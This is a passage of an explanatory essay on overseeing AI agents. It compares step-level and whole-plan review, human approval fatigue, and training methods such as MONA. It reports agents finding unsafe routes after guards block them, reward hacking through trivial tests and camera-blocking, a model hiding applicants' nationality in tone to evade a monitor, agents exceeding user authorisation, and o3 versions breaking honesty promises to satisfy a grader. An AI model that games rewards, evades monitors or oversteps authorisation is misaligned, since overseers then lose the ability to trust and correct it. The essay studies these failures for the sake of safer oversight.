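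*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for controlling agents, concludes that runtime monitors give guarantees only for the next step or a short way ahead. It also describes agents that found other unsafe routes after a guard blocked the direct one. According to the survey, no current system reliably closes the gap between safe actions and safely completed tasks at scale.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines whole-plan review with history-aware review to try to close the gap. In the system it describes, also called Soteria, the agent writes its plan as a set of branches. Before the first step, software tries to prove that every branch follows the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. A monitor then checks each action as the agent takes it. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent can look in the plan for another way forward.

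On 207 tasks with four language models, no run under Soteria broke a rule, while the other methods reached at most 93 percent compliance. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded on 88 percent of airline tasks and 90 percent of retail tasks, compared with 56 and 47 percent for the best alternative. On a harder set of file and document tasks, it succeeded on only 19 percent. When the plan was checked in advance but the monitor was removed, a smaller model still broke the airline rules 12 times in 50 tasks, partly because agents don't always follow their plans.

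Perfect compliance here means compliance with the rules that Soteria enforces. People had to check those rules by hand, and while auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some and added others. The proof also assumes that each tool behaves as described.

A plan may also pass Soteria's check for getting stuck if it ends in a safe refusal instead of success. That makes sense for an airline agent that declines to cancel a ticket. But the clinic plan could also pass even if one branch stops after a failed inspection, when patients already have nowhere to go. To rule this out, the hospital would have to require that patients have an open clinic wherever the plan may end.

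## What tests of step review and plan review have found

Soteria, MENTOR and similar systems enforce rules that people wrote in advance. Where no rule covers a case, a person or a model has to judge it, and only experiments can show how well they do. Researchers have tested two claims that the arguments rely on: that a reviewer who sees one step at a time misses harms that arise between steps, and that people review plans more carefully than steps.

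### Napkins beside the stove

*PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested the first claim on plans for household robots. In its opening example, a robot turns on a burner and then puts napkins beside the stove. Each step looks safe when judged from a picture of the kitchen taken beforehand, but together they may start a fire.

The test has 50 tasks, each with one safe and one unsafe plan for the same instruction and starting picture. AI models drafted the candidates, and experts kept those that were valid and difficult. Every step of an unsafe plan looks safe when judged alone.

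Three small detectors then judged the plans in two ways. In the stepwise test, a detector compared each subtask with the starting picture, and the plan counted as unsafe if any subtask did. In the whole-plan test, the detector read the entire plan at once. Two of the detectors are versions of PlanGuard, with 2 billion and 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), both trained on whole plans. The third, EMBGuard, is another team's detector for single subtasks.

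Accuracy is the percentage of correct verdicts. F1 combines precision, the share of rejected plans that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe plans that the detector rejects:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector gets a high F1 only if its precision and recall are both high. The published accuracy and F1 are enough to work out how many plans of each kind a detector rejected.

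| Detector | What it judged | Unsafe plans rejected, of 50 | Safe plans rejected, of 50 | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard 2B | Subtasks | 30 | 24 | 56 | 57.7 |
| PlanGuard 2B | Whole plan | 44 | 27 | 67 | 72.7 |
| PlanGuard 0.8B | Subtasks | 31 | 23 | 58 | 59.6 |
| PlanGuard 0.8B | Whole plan | 39 | 29 | 60 | 66.1 |
| EMBGuard 2B | Subtasks | 32 | 33 | 49 | 55.7 |
| EMBGuard 2B | Whole plan | 27 | 22 | 55 | 54.5 |

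The larger PlanGuard could barely tell safe plans from unsafe ones when it judged subtasks. When it read whole plans, it caught 14 more unsafe ones and wrongly rejected only three more safe ones. The smaller PlanGuard mostly just became stricter. Its F1 of 66.1 is slightly below the 66.7 that a detector would get by calling every plan unsafe. EMBGuard became more lenient, and its F1 did not improve.

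So the evidence that whole-plan review helps comes mainly from one model. That model was trained on whole plans, and some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the format. It was also right about only 67 percent of these plans, compared with 87 percent on the main test of 1,992 plans. A detector that reviews a whole plan can still miss how the steps interact.

The experts chose these cases because they had this structure, so the test doesn't measure how often real plans have it. That frequency affects what share of rejections are correct. If one plan in 100 were unsafe in this way, the larger model's error rates would produce 88 correct rejections and about 5,350 false alarms in 10,000 plans. Most ordinary safe plans would be easier to judge than the ones in this test, so the real number of false alarms should be much lower, but there would still be few correct rejections. Other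 benchmarks don't help much in estimating the frequency. *SafePred* (2026), which describes a guard that tries to predict the later effects of an agent's actions, reports that these benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations and leave out delayed or cumulative harm.

The stepwise test also compared every subtask, even late ones, with the starting picture. A reviewer who looked at the kitchen again after the first step would see a lit burner, and putting napkins beside it is plainly dangerous. The result therefore counts against reviewing steps in isolation, but Chen and colleagues did not test review that takes earlier steps into account. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, comes closer because the guard receives the state of the computer just before each proposed action.

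### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on two tasks. In the first, the models judged whether a single action, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot, was safe in a household described in text. In the second, they wrote a complete plan for a chore in a home with about 12 potential hazards, such as a metal spoon left in the microwave. The table gives results for four of the models. For the last two columns, the prompt also included safety guidelines and examples of safe plans.

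| Model | Unsafe actions recognised (%) | Plans with no hazard, basic prompt (%) | With guidelines and examples (%) | After the model also reviewed its plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 37 | 79 | 85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97 | 30 | 61 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 31 | 61 | 72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 | 28 | 51 | 51 |

Most of the bad plans contain a bad action, so these results don't clearly support Moore, even though the models that produced the plans are good at judging actions. A simulator ran each plan and checked every action against the state of the home at that moment. When it found a hazard during the run, a reviewer who knew the current state could have refused that action.

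The models were better at reviewing actions than at writing safe plans. A reviewer judges whether one given action is safe, while a writer has to plan how to cook a potato in a home with about 96 objects, without being told that the spoon is a hazard. The writer also has more chances to make a mistake. A model that dealt correctly with each of 12 hazards 92 percent of the time, independently, would get all 12 right only 37 percent of the time. That could account for much of Qwen3-32B's difficulty with planning, but not Gemini's. Gemini scored 99.2 percent on unsafe actions, and a model that handled each hazard correctly at that rate would avoid all 12 about 91 percent of the time.

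Reviewing their own plans made the three stronger models safer, which suggests that they could catch some of what they had missed while writing. But GPT-5 mini completed 61 percent of the tasks after this review, down from 80 percent.

However, a step reviewer would miss some of the hazards in CAPSafe. The simulator also inspected the home at the end and counted a stove left on or a fridge left open as a hazard. No plan contains the step "leave the stove on", so a step reviewer is never asked to approve it. Even after the models had reviewed their plans, a third of the unsafe runs ended with a hazard of this kind. A step reviewer would also miss the omission by the hospital agent that phones 99 patients and skips the hundredth. Someone reading the whole plan could notice that no step turns the stove off, and so could a history-aware reviewer who had to approve the agent's claim to have finished.

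Agents also get the order of steps wrong when they carry out a task themselves. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on long computer tasks with simulated tools. In some tasks the user meant no harm, but doing the subtasks in the wrong order, or overlooking how one depended on another, would be unsafe or waste money. The models handled these tasks safely 29 percent of the time on average, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so 62 percent of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

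The models did even worse, at 7 percent, when the request was vague and they should have asked what the user meant. In one case, a user wants theatre tickets paid for with "the card we used last time", but the account has several cards on file. An agent that guesses makes its mistake in a single step, and a reviewer who has read the request can object to that step. The most common failure with well-meaning users on this benchmark was therefore one that step review could catch, although the test included no reviewers. The researchers also built the cases to contain traps and dropped those that seemed too simple, so the percentages don't show how often either problem comes up in ordinary work.

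### Checkers that see the history

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained an automated reviewer that judges each of an agent's actions in light of the earlier ones. It can also judge a complete record of the agent's work afterwards. It correctly judged 85 percent of single actions and 83 percent of complete records. The two scores come from different sets of cases, so their similarity doesn't show that steps and wholes are about equally easy to judge.

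The training data also limit what StepGuard can show about holism. The researchers generated unsafe plans in which one particular action was the first to go wrong, and discarded any plan without a unique action of this kind. This is a sensible way to teach a model where to intervene, but it would have excluded any plan in which 200 small risks add up, so the model had no such plans to learn from.

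Skill at judging single steps seems to be partly separate from skill at judging complete records. When Zheng and colleagues added partial records to StepGuard's training, its accuracy on complete records rose from 80 to 84 percent. They also tested AgentDoG, an earlier guard that some of the same researchers had helped to build from a small general-purpose model. AgentDoG, however, had a higher F1 than the original model on complete records (78 against 63) and a lower one on single steps (61 against 69). An overseer who chooses a checker for its results on one kind of test may therefore get worse results than expected on the other.

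Showing a checker more history can make it less accurate. When Anthropic's engineers gave the checker in Claude Code the agent's messages and the results of its actions, as well as the user's messages and the actions, it did worse on a set of cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The engineers suspect that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less chance to influence the decision.

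*BraveGuard* (2026) argues that checking actions one by one misses risks that come from their combination over time, and describes guards that learn from complete records. But in *TRACE* (2026), which also concerns judging an agent's whole record, most of the missed unsafe cases were dangerous because of how one step led to another. Whole-plan and history-aware reviewers both have the information that an isolated step leaves out, but they can still fail to connect it.

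### Three percent and thirty-nine percent

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than permission prompts.

That may be right, but the two percentages measure different things, because one plan covers many steps. Suppose a user reviews each step in a plan as carefully as if it were presented alone, and has an independent 3 percent chance of objecting to each one. The chance of objecting to at least one of *n* steps is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which reaches 39 percent at about 16 steps. If plans in Claude Code typically cover about 16 steps that would each have needed approval, users could be just as careful with steps as with plans.

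Users also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a simpler design or remembering a requirement they forgot to mention. Sending a plan back is how they ask for changes, and it disrupts little because the work hasn't started, whereas refusing a command halfway through interrupts the work. Most commands are also routine, as Anthropic points out, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. To find out whether people are reviewing carefully, someone has to give them a request they ought to refuse.

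### One planted command

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with the dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts.

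Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, and did equally well late in a session. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they stopped. Requiring both to approve would therefore have caught 943 commands, hardly more than the check alone.

This is strong evidence that people stop paying attention when they approve one command after another. It isn't evidence for holism, because the planted command was dangerous by itself, and a careful reader could have refused it without knowing the rest of the plan. The study also doesn't show that people review plans better, since nobody planted a dangerous line in a plan. A user who rejects many plans over their design might still skim past a dangerous command in one.

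Other reasons for caution are that Anthropic was testing its own product and that the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk. The automated check also does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic's engineers report that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses they examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had consented to.

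People did much better in a smaller study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). It had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60 percent of these seven. But the actions were described in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were ones to block. Anthropic's testers had to notice one bad command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is much closer to the daily work of reviewing coding agents.

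Yan also tested two ways of asking people less often. In the first, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 54 percent of the seven, so there is no sign that fewer requests made them more careful, at least in such a short session. In the second, participants set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two thirds of the time. This group blocked 40 percent of such actions overall.

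Setting general rules is different from reviewing a plan, because the participants didn't know what the assistant was going to do. Still, most of them put the decision off and then said yes, which counts against the idea that people become more careful simply by deciding beforehand.

### When people see the plan first

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of plan review and step review. It gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as changing currency and planning a trip, to do with an AI assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, but the study is relevant here for how people reviewed the assistant's work. Some could edit its plan before it started, some could approve or correct each action as it came, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six plans had flaws.

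Depending on the task and the group, 79 to 97 percent of people who saw a flawed plan but couldn't edit it said they trusted it to produce a correct result. People who could edit plans were no better at telling good plans from bad ones. They improved one flawed plan slightly but introduced mistakes into the three correct plans.

Two of the tasks show what each kind of review can catch. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant took only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when it carried out the plan. The table gives the percentage of people in each group whose task ended correctly.

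| What people could do | Currency task, with a flaw in the plan (%) | Trip task, with an error in carrying out the plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 6 |
| Approve or correct each action | 0 | 23 |
| Edit the plan | 10 | 3 |
| Both | 13 | 22 |

Reviewing the plan helped only on the task with a flawed plan, and reviewing the actions helped only on the task where an error appeared later. Even the best groups failed at these two tasks most of the time, and across all six tasks the groups did not differ reliably. He and colleagues also measured whether the assistant got the task right, not whether it did anything morally wrong. But the pattern is what one would expect if plans and steps each contain mistakes that the other doesn't show, which gives an overseer a practical reason to review both.

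Better displays may not solve the problem of attention. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, they found errors faster and felt more confident. Their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, however, which suggests that a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of review quality.

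*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants in which confirming the agent's work at intermediate points cut task time by about 14 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. This is encouraging for approval in layers, but the experiment measured speed and preference, which don't establish that a review is safe.

### The missing experiment

No study reported here had reviewers judge the same plans in all three ways: as isolated steps, as steps with their history, and as wholes. PlanGuard's test did not include steps with their history, and the study of everyday assistants did not separate the two kinds of step review. Anthropic's study planted its command only among steps.

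Such an experiment would need several kinds of bad plan, because each group of reviewers would have different information. The table shows what each group could find out if it paid full attention.

| What is wrong with the plan | Isolated steps | Steps with history | Whole plan in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command is dangerous by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The phone line closes while a deadline is running | No | Yes | Yes, if the plan gives the dates |
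| Step 1 reveals that some patients can reply only by phone | No | Yes | No |
| 200 small risks add up | No | Only by keeping a running total | Only by adding up the risks |

Each bad plan would need a safe version that differs as little as possible, such as the waiting-list plan with the phone line closing on day 15. Otherwise a reviewer could do well by refusing everything. The researchers would also have to run the plans in a simulator so that the history group could see real results. CAPSafe's simulator already tracks the state of a home after every action, and something similar could work for a hospital's booking system.

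Plans with one dangerous command would measure attention. If people caught that command more often in a whole plan than in a series of requests, they would be reading plans more carefully, and Anthropic's interpretation of the 39 percent would have better support. The other plans would test what reviewers can work out from the information they have. If the history group caught the phone-line closure as often as the whole-plan group, that would support the view that a reviewer can judge steps one at a time when given their full circumstances, at least where steps interact. If the history group approved the plan with 200 small risks but the whole-plan group refused it, that would be evidence that some plans need a verdict separate from the verdicts on their steps.

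People with the same facts may respond differently to "is this step acceptable?" and "what does this step add to what the agent has already done?", so researchers should split the history group between the two questions. Fatigue also matters, because someone reviewing a 40-step plan step by step makes 40 decisions, while someone reviewing it as a whole makes one. The researchers would have to decide whether to give both reviewers the same total time or let each take as long as they would at work.

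The experiment would have to be larger than PlanGuard's test. If one form of review is right 56 percent of the time and another 67 percent, researchers need about 300 independent verdicts on each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, though fewer may be enough if both groups judge the same plans. They would still know only how reviewers handle plans designed to be difficult. To learn how much the difference matters in practice, they would also have to draw plans at random from agents' ordinary work, follow them to the end, and count how many did harm that no single step revealed.

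## What happens when AI systems are trained to win approval

Such an experiment would hold the agent's plans fixed and vary only how people review them. But developers can also use reviewers' verdicts to train the agent. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common. The plans then change in response to the verdicts, so a bad plan that was rare at first can become common.

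Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent practises the waiting-list task on simulated hospitals, and in 1 percent of attempts it happens to close the evening line during the reply period. A step reviewer approves every step either way, and a shorter published list earns a higher reward. Closing the line early shortens the list, so those attempts score higher. If each round of training multiplies the odds of an early closure by 1.5, the agent closes the line early in 37 percent of attempts after 10 rounds and 97 percent after 20. Early closure becomes more common because it scores well and the reviewer approves it, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone.

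Rewarding the approvals instead of the published figure would remove that pressure, since both versions of the plan win the same five approvals. But training would then favour vaguer descriptions, because a request to "close a little-used line" will win approval more often than a request to "close a line that some patients need this week".

### Acting on predicted approval

Some researchers have nevertheless proposed building agents around the approval of single actions. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described "approval-directed agents", which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites as a forerunner of its own method. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each available action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It has no separate goal, such as a short waiting list, to pursue without the overseer's knowledge.

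Christiano expects the mistakes of such a system to be fairly mild. An overseer who gives careless ratings gets a careless agent, whereas someone who specifies a goal wrongly may get an agent that works against them and has a reason to hide it. The drawback is that the agent does only what looks good to the overseer. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

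Christiano also suggests that if the overseer is coherent, steps they rate highly will lead to overall behaviour they approve of. Step approval relies on this assumption, which depends heavily on what counts as "coherent". Someone could rate each of the 50 cuts to the advice line highly and still reject the result, and it is not obvious that this person is incoherent. Tenenbaum and Raffman would say that no single rating was wrong.

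The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks that a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer would instead rate a fatal crossing −1,000, the expected rating of driving falls to about −9 and the agent takes the detour. An approval form that records only yes or no also fails to distinguish a minor mistake from a fatal one, which is a defect at least for an agent that has to guess the answer.

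### Correct steps and correct answers

Most of the evidence on rewarding individual steps comes from mathematics, where people can check both the reasoning and the answer. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores each step of the reasoning.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared outcome and process supervision on school word problems. For outcome supervision, they had a model write many solutions and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer. For process supervision, they trained it to imitate solutions that people had written step by step. They also trained judges, models that score solutions, and used them to pick the best of 96 attempts. The last column of the table counts only problems the model answered correctly.

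| Training | Wrong final answer (%) | Right answer with a faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Written-out steps | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers only, with a judge trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Written-out steps, with a judge trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The two methods produced nearly the same number of right answers, but the model trained only on answers more often reached them by bad reasoning. One of its solutions gave the correct number of face masks after stating that there are two days in a day. The figures for faulty steps are rough because the raters often disagreed. Counting only faults that both raters saw lowers the figure from 19.8 to 7.9 percent for the model trained only on answers, and from 11.4 to 4.8 percent for the other model.

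The people who labelled steps for the judge marked the first step that contained wrong information or made it impossible to reach the correct solution without undoing that step. Every earlier step counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. Each label therefore depended on the earlier steps and on what could still follow, much as a history-aware reviewer's verdict would.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Their judge gave each step a probability of being correct and multiplied the probabilities to score the solution:

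score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The judge trained on individual steps multiplies their scores, so a solution with 20 steps at 99 percent each scores 82 percent. When it chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2 percent of the time. On newer science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a judge trained on final answers. The two judges had different training data, but training on steps also produced better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of judge were trained on the same solutions.

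Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions to earn high scores from the judge. Their result shows that step scores help in choosing among solutions, but not what happens when a model is trained to raise those scores. Such training is a concern because *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests two such judges and concludes that they mostly detect fluent writing. By searching for text that the judges scored highly, the researchers raised the scores of flawed solutions up to fourfold, and the same tricks worked on new problems.

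It is also unclear whether step labels are necessary in principle. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large (for 200 steps, even a quadratic factor is 40,000). More importantly for moral questions, the theorem is about how much data a learner needs, and more data doesn't help if the outcome score leaves out the harm.

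### From correct steps to acceptable actions

Mathematics is a favourable case for outcome supervision because faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues found that a judge trained only on final answers agreed with people's step labels 85 percent of the time, but with the labels it was trained on 77 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to check the steps because that was easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold elsewhere, since bad conduct can improve a score. An assistant might raise users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. In the waiting-list case, the harmful closure improves the published figure.

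That strengthens the case for scoring actions directly, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's single action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. Developers already do this in mathematics with a method called Math-Shepherd, which rates a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer (*LeanPRM*, 2026). Applied to the closure of the phone line, it would measure how often the hospital ends up with a short list. The rating would look like an assessment of the step itself, but it would leave out whatever the outcome score left out.

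Agents also make such ratings harder to collect. As *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out, nobody can go back and try 20 continuations after an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. People can label the steps instead, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides human labels for agents that use tools. But those labels rate whether a step was effective rather than whether it was morally acceptable, so closing the phone line could be rated well because it saved money.

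The mathematical results are good evidence that rewarding a model for outcomes can teach it to reach them in bad ways. They are much weaker evidence that people can label an agent's actions as morally acceptable as confidently as they label the steps of a proof as correct, because a later action can make an earlier one harmful, whereas a valid inference stays valid whatever follows it.

### Scoring a step for its future

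MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is meant to keep the advantages of step scores without needing an overseer who can recognise a bad plan. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises:

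reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. The overseer scores its expected long-run usefulness, without waiting to see what it leads to.
3. Training makes the action more or less likely according to that score alone.
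4. The agent takes the next action, and no reward for it flows back to the previous one.

Under ordinary training, the shorter waiting list on day 14 adds to the agent's reward for closing the phone line on Tuesday. Under MONA, the agent's only reward for the closure is what the overseer gives on Tuesday. If the overseer sees no way that closing the line would help with the waiting list, the agent gets no credit for that, even if the overseer doesn't notice the harm to patients. The agent may still get some reward for saving money. MONA removes the incentive to combine the deadline with the closure, but the agent could still combine them by accident.

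Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing code. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.

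The second setting is closer to a moral case. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never penalised this. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the decisions changed under ordinary training but not under MONA. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

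The first model discriminates against applicants, but a reviewer who checks each step separately could easily approve both of its steps. The summary doesn't mention nationality, and the decision follows from the summary. The model learned to discriminate because the reward for the decision also shaped how it wrote the summary.

The third setting is a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn twice the reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Using data that the original team released, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network agent did this in 91.5 percent of cases under ordinary training and never under MONA, where it did what the designers intended 99.9 percent of the time.

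In all three settings, ordinary training caused the problem even though the agent received scores for single steps. Scoring steps is therefore not enough. If training adds up the scores over a whole run, the agent can still learn to take one step because it raises a later step's score.

### What the overseer must foresee

Although MONA scores one action at a time, as step approval does, each score includes the overseer's forecast about the whole plan. If the overseer scores each step by the difference it makes to the plan's expected value, the scores add up without Moore's separate entry for the combination, as they did when closing the phone line counted as −18. The assessment is still holistic, because the overseer's forecast has to account for how the steps combine.

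The forecast must not be based on observed results. Farquhar and colleagues tried giving each loan summary to a fixed copy of the model and scoring the summary by the decision the copy made. The hidden discrimination came back, because summaries whose tone hinted at the applicant's nationality led the copy to higher-scoring decisions. The researchers allow an overseer to rely on a prediction market, but caution that traders who noticed the hint might correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was expected to score well.

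Keeping results out of the forecast means that an action's score must not depend on what the action later turns out to achieve. This rules out Math-Shepherd's method of labelling steps, but an overseer may still look at what earlier steps have already done, such as who is on the list, before scoring the next one.

An overseer with limited foresight also limits the agent. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move, because nobody would have approved it in advance. A hospital can probably manage without brilliant strategies for shortening its waiting list, but a company may be at a disadvantage if its competitors use ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for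 the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

The agent may perform much worse when a learned overseer replaces a perfect one. Heath trained models to predict which moves in the grid would lead to the intended result and used their predictions as approval. The best version never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. These were short pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have needed more practice. Because it had hardly learned to do anything, the lack of camera blocking is little evidence that learned approval prevents cheating.

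MONA doesn't prevent single-step cheating either. In the programming task, a model could write code that just lists the expected answers to the tests. An agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that an action is better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. If the overseer approved a chain of commands as one action, the agent could hide a whole strategy inside a single step.

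### Searching for the judge's mistakes

The AI researcher Alex Turner objects to agents that aim to find the plan a judge rates highest. Such an agent is aiming for a high rating rather than a good plan, and the highest-rated plans may be ones that fool the judge. His objection applies to having the overseer score the whole plan directly, which may seem simpler than including a forecast about the whole plan in the score.

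The more plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that fools the judge. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 wrongly gets the top score. An agent that considers ten random plans has a 0.1 percent chance of finding such a plan. With the same judge, an agent that considers 50,000 has a more than 99 percent chance, and if it finds one, it will choose it over every plan that the judge scored correctly.

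Judges can also make ordinary mistakes. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues had 126 people answer questions using plans written by language models. They conclude that training models on which plans people prefer does not align well with what helps them. An agent that searched for the most likeable plan would widen the gap between what people prefer and what helps them.

Turner objects to what an agent aims at, and explicitly does not object to giving rewards during training. A model trained on a judge's scores might come to care about the task instead of the scores. In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Turner argues that an agent's values can steer its search without being what it tries to maximise. An agent that cares about patients does not want a plan that merely seems good for them, so it will try to avoid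 fooling itself.

Whether training produces that kind of agent is partly an empirical question. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies on invented documents about what the grader, the program that scores the model, would reward. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

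| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion (%) | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 |

The late version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and models that companies release also receive safety training. But the result makes Turner's worry harder to dismiss as a problem only for badly designed agents, since ordinary training on scores moved this one towards caring about them. Good behaviour in front of a reviewer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

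Critics reply to Turner that the alternative has the same weakness. Someone has to instil the right values in the agent, usually by rewarding good behaviour, and a judge who mistakes a shorter list for healthier patients will teach the agent to value short lists. They add that the judge need not be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit the judge's errors, and that the judge could examine the agent's reasoning as well as its finished plan. A comment on *some of my disagreements with list of lethalities* adds that optimising against a learned score is sometimes unavoidable, because there is no existing behaviour to copy and no true score to learn from.

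The replies show that Turner's alternative also needs a good judge, but the two cases seem to differ in degree. A judge used only in training has to handle just the plans that come up in training, while a judge whose rating is the agent's goal has to handle every plan the agent can think of for as long as it runs.

Scoring each step separately only partly avoids the objection. If an agent has ten possible actions at each of 40 steps, a judge of whole plans may have to rate any of 10⁴⁰ plans, while a judge of steps compares only ten actions at a time. Turner accepts that the problem is mild when there are few possible actions. But if an action can be a three-paragraph message, there are enough possible messages for a clever agent to find one that fools the judge. The fourfold inflation in *Reward Under Attack* came from judges that score steps. Unless training is as short-sighted as MONA's,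 the agent can also use early steps to reach a situation in which the judge makes mistakes.

### Step scores and whole-run scores for agents

Developers who train agents have a practical reason to score both individual steps and whole runs. *StepSafe* (2026) explains that a common method gives every part of a run the same credit. One bad action in a run of 40 therefore counts against the other 39 as well. Step scores can locate the mistake, but they can also be high for a run that fails. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step judges may rate wrong but fluent solutions highly, and combines their scores with a reward for the right answer.

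The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination for an agent that operates a phone. A judge decides how many sub-goals a task requires, and the score for a whole run is:

½ × (sub-goals reached ÷ sub-goals required) + ½ × (sub-goals required ÷ steps taken)

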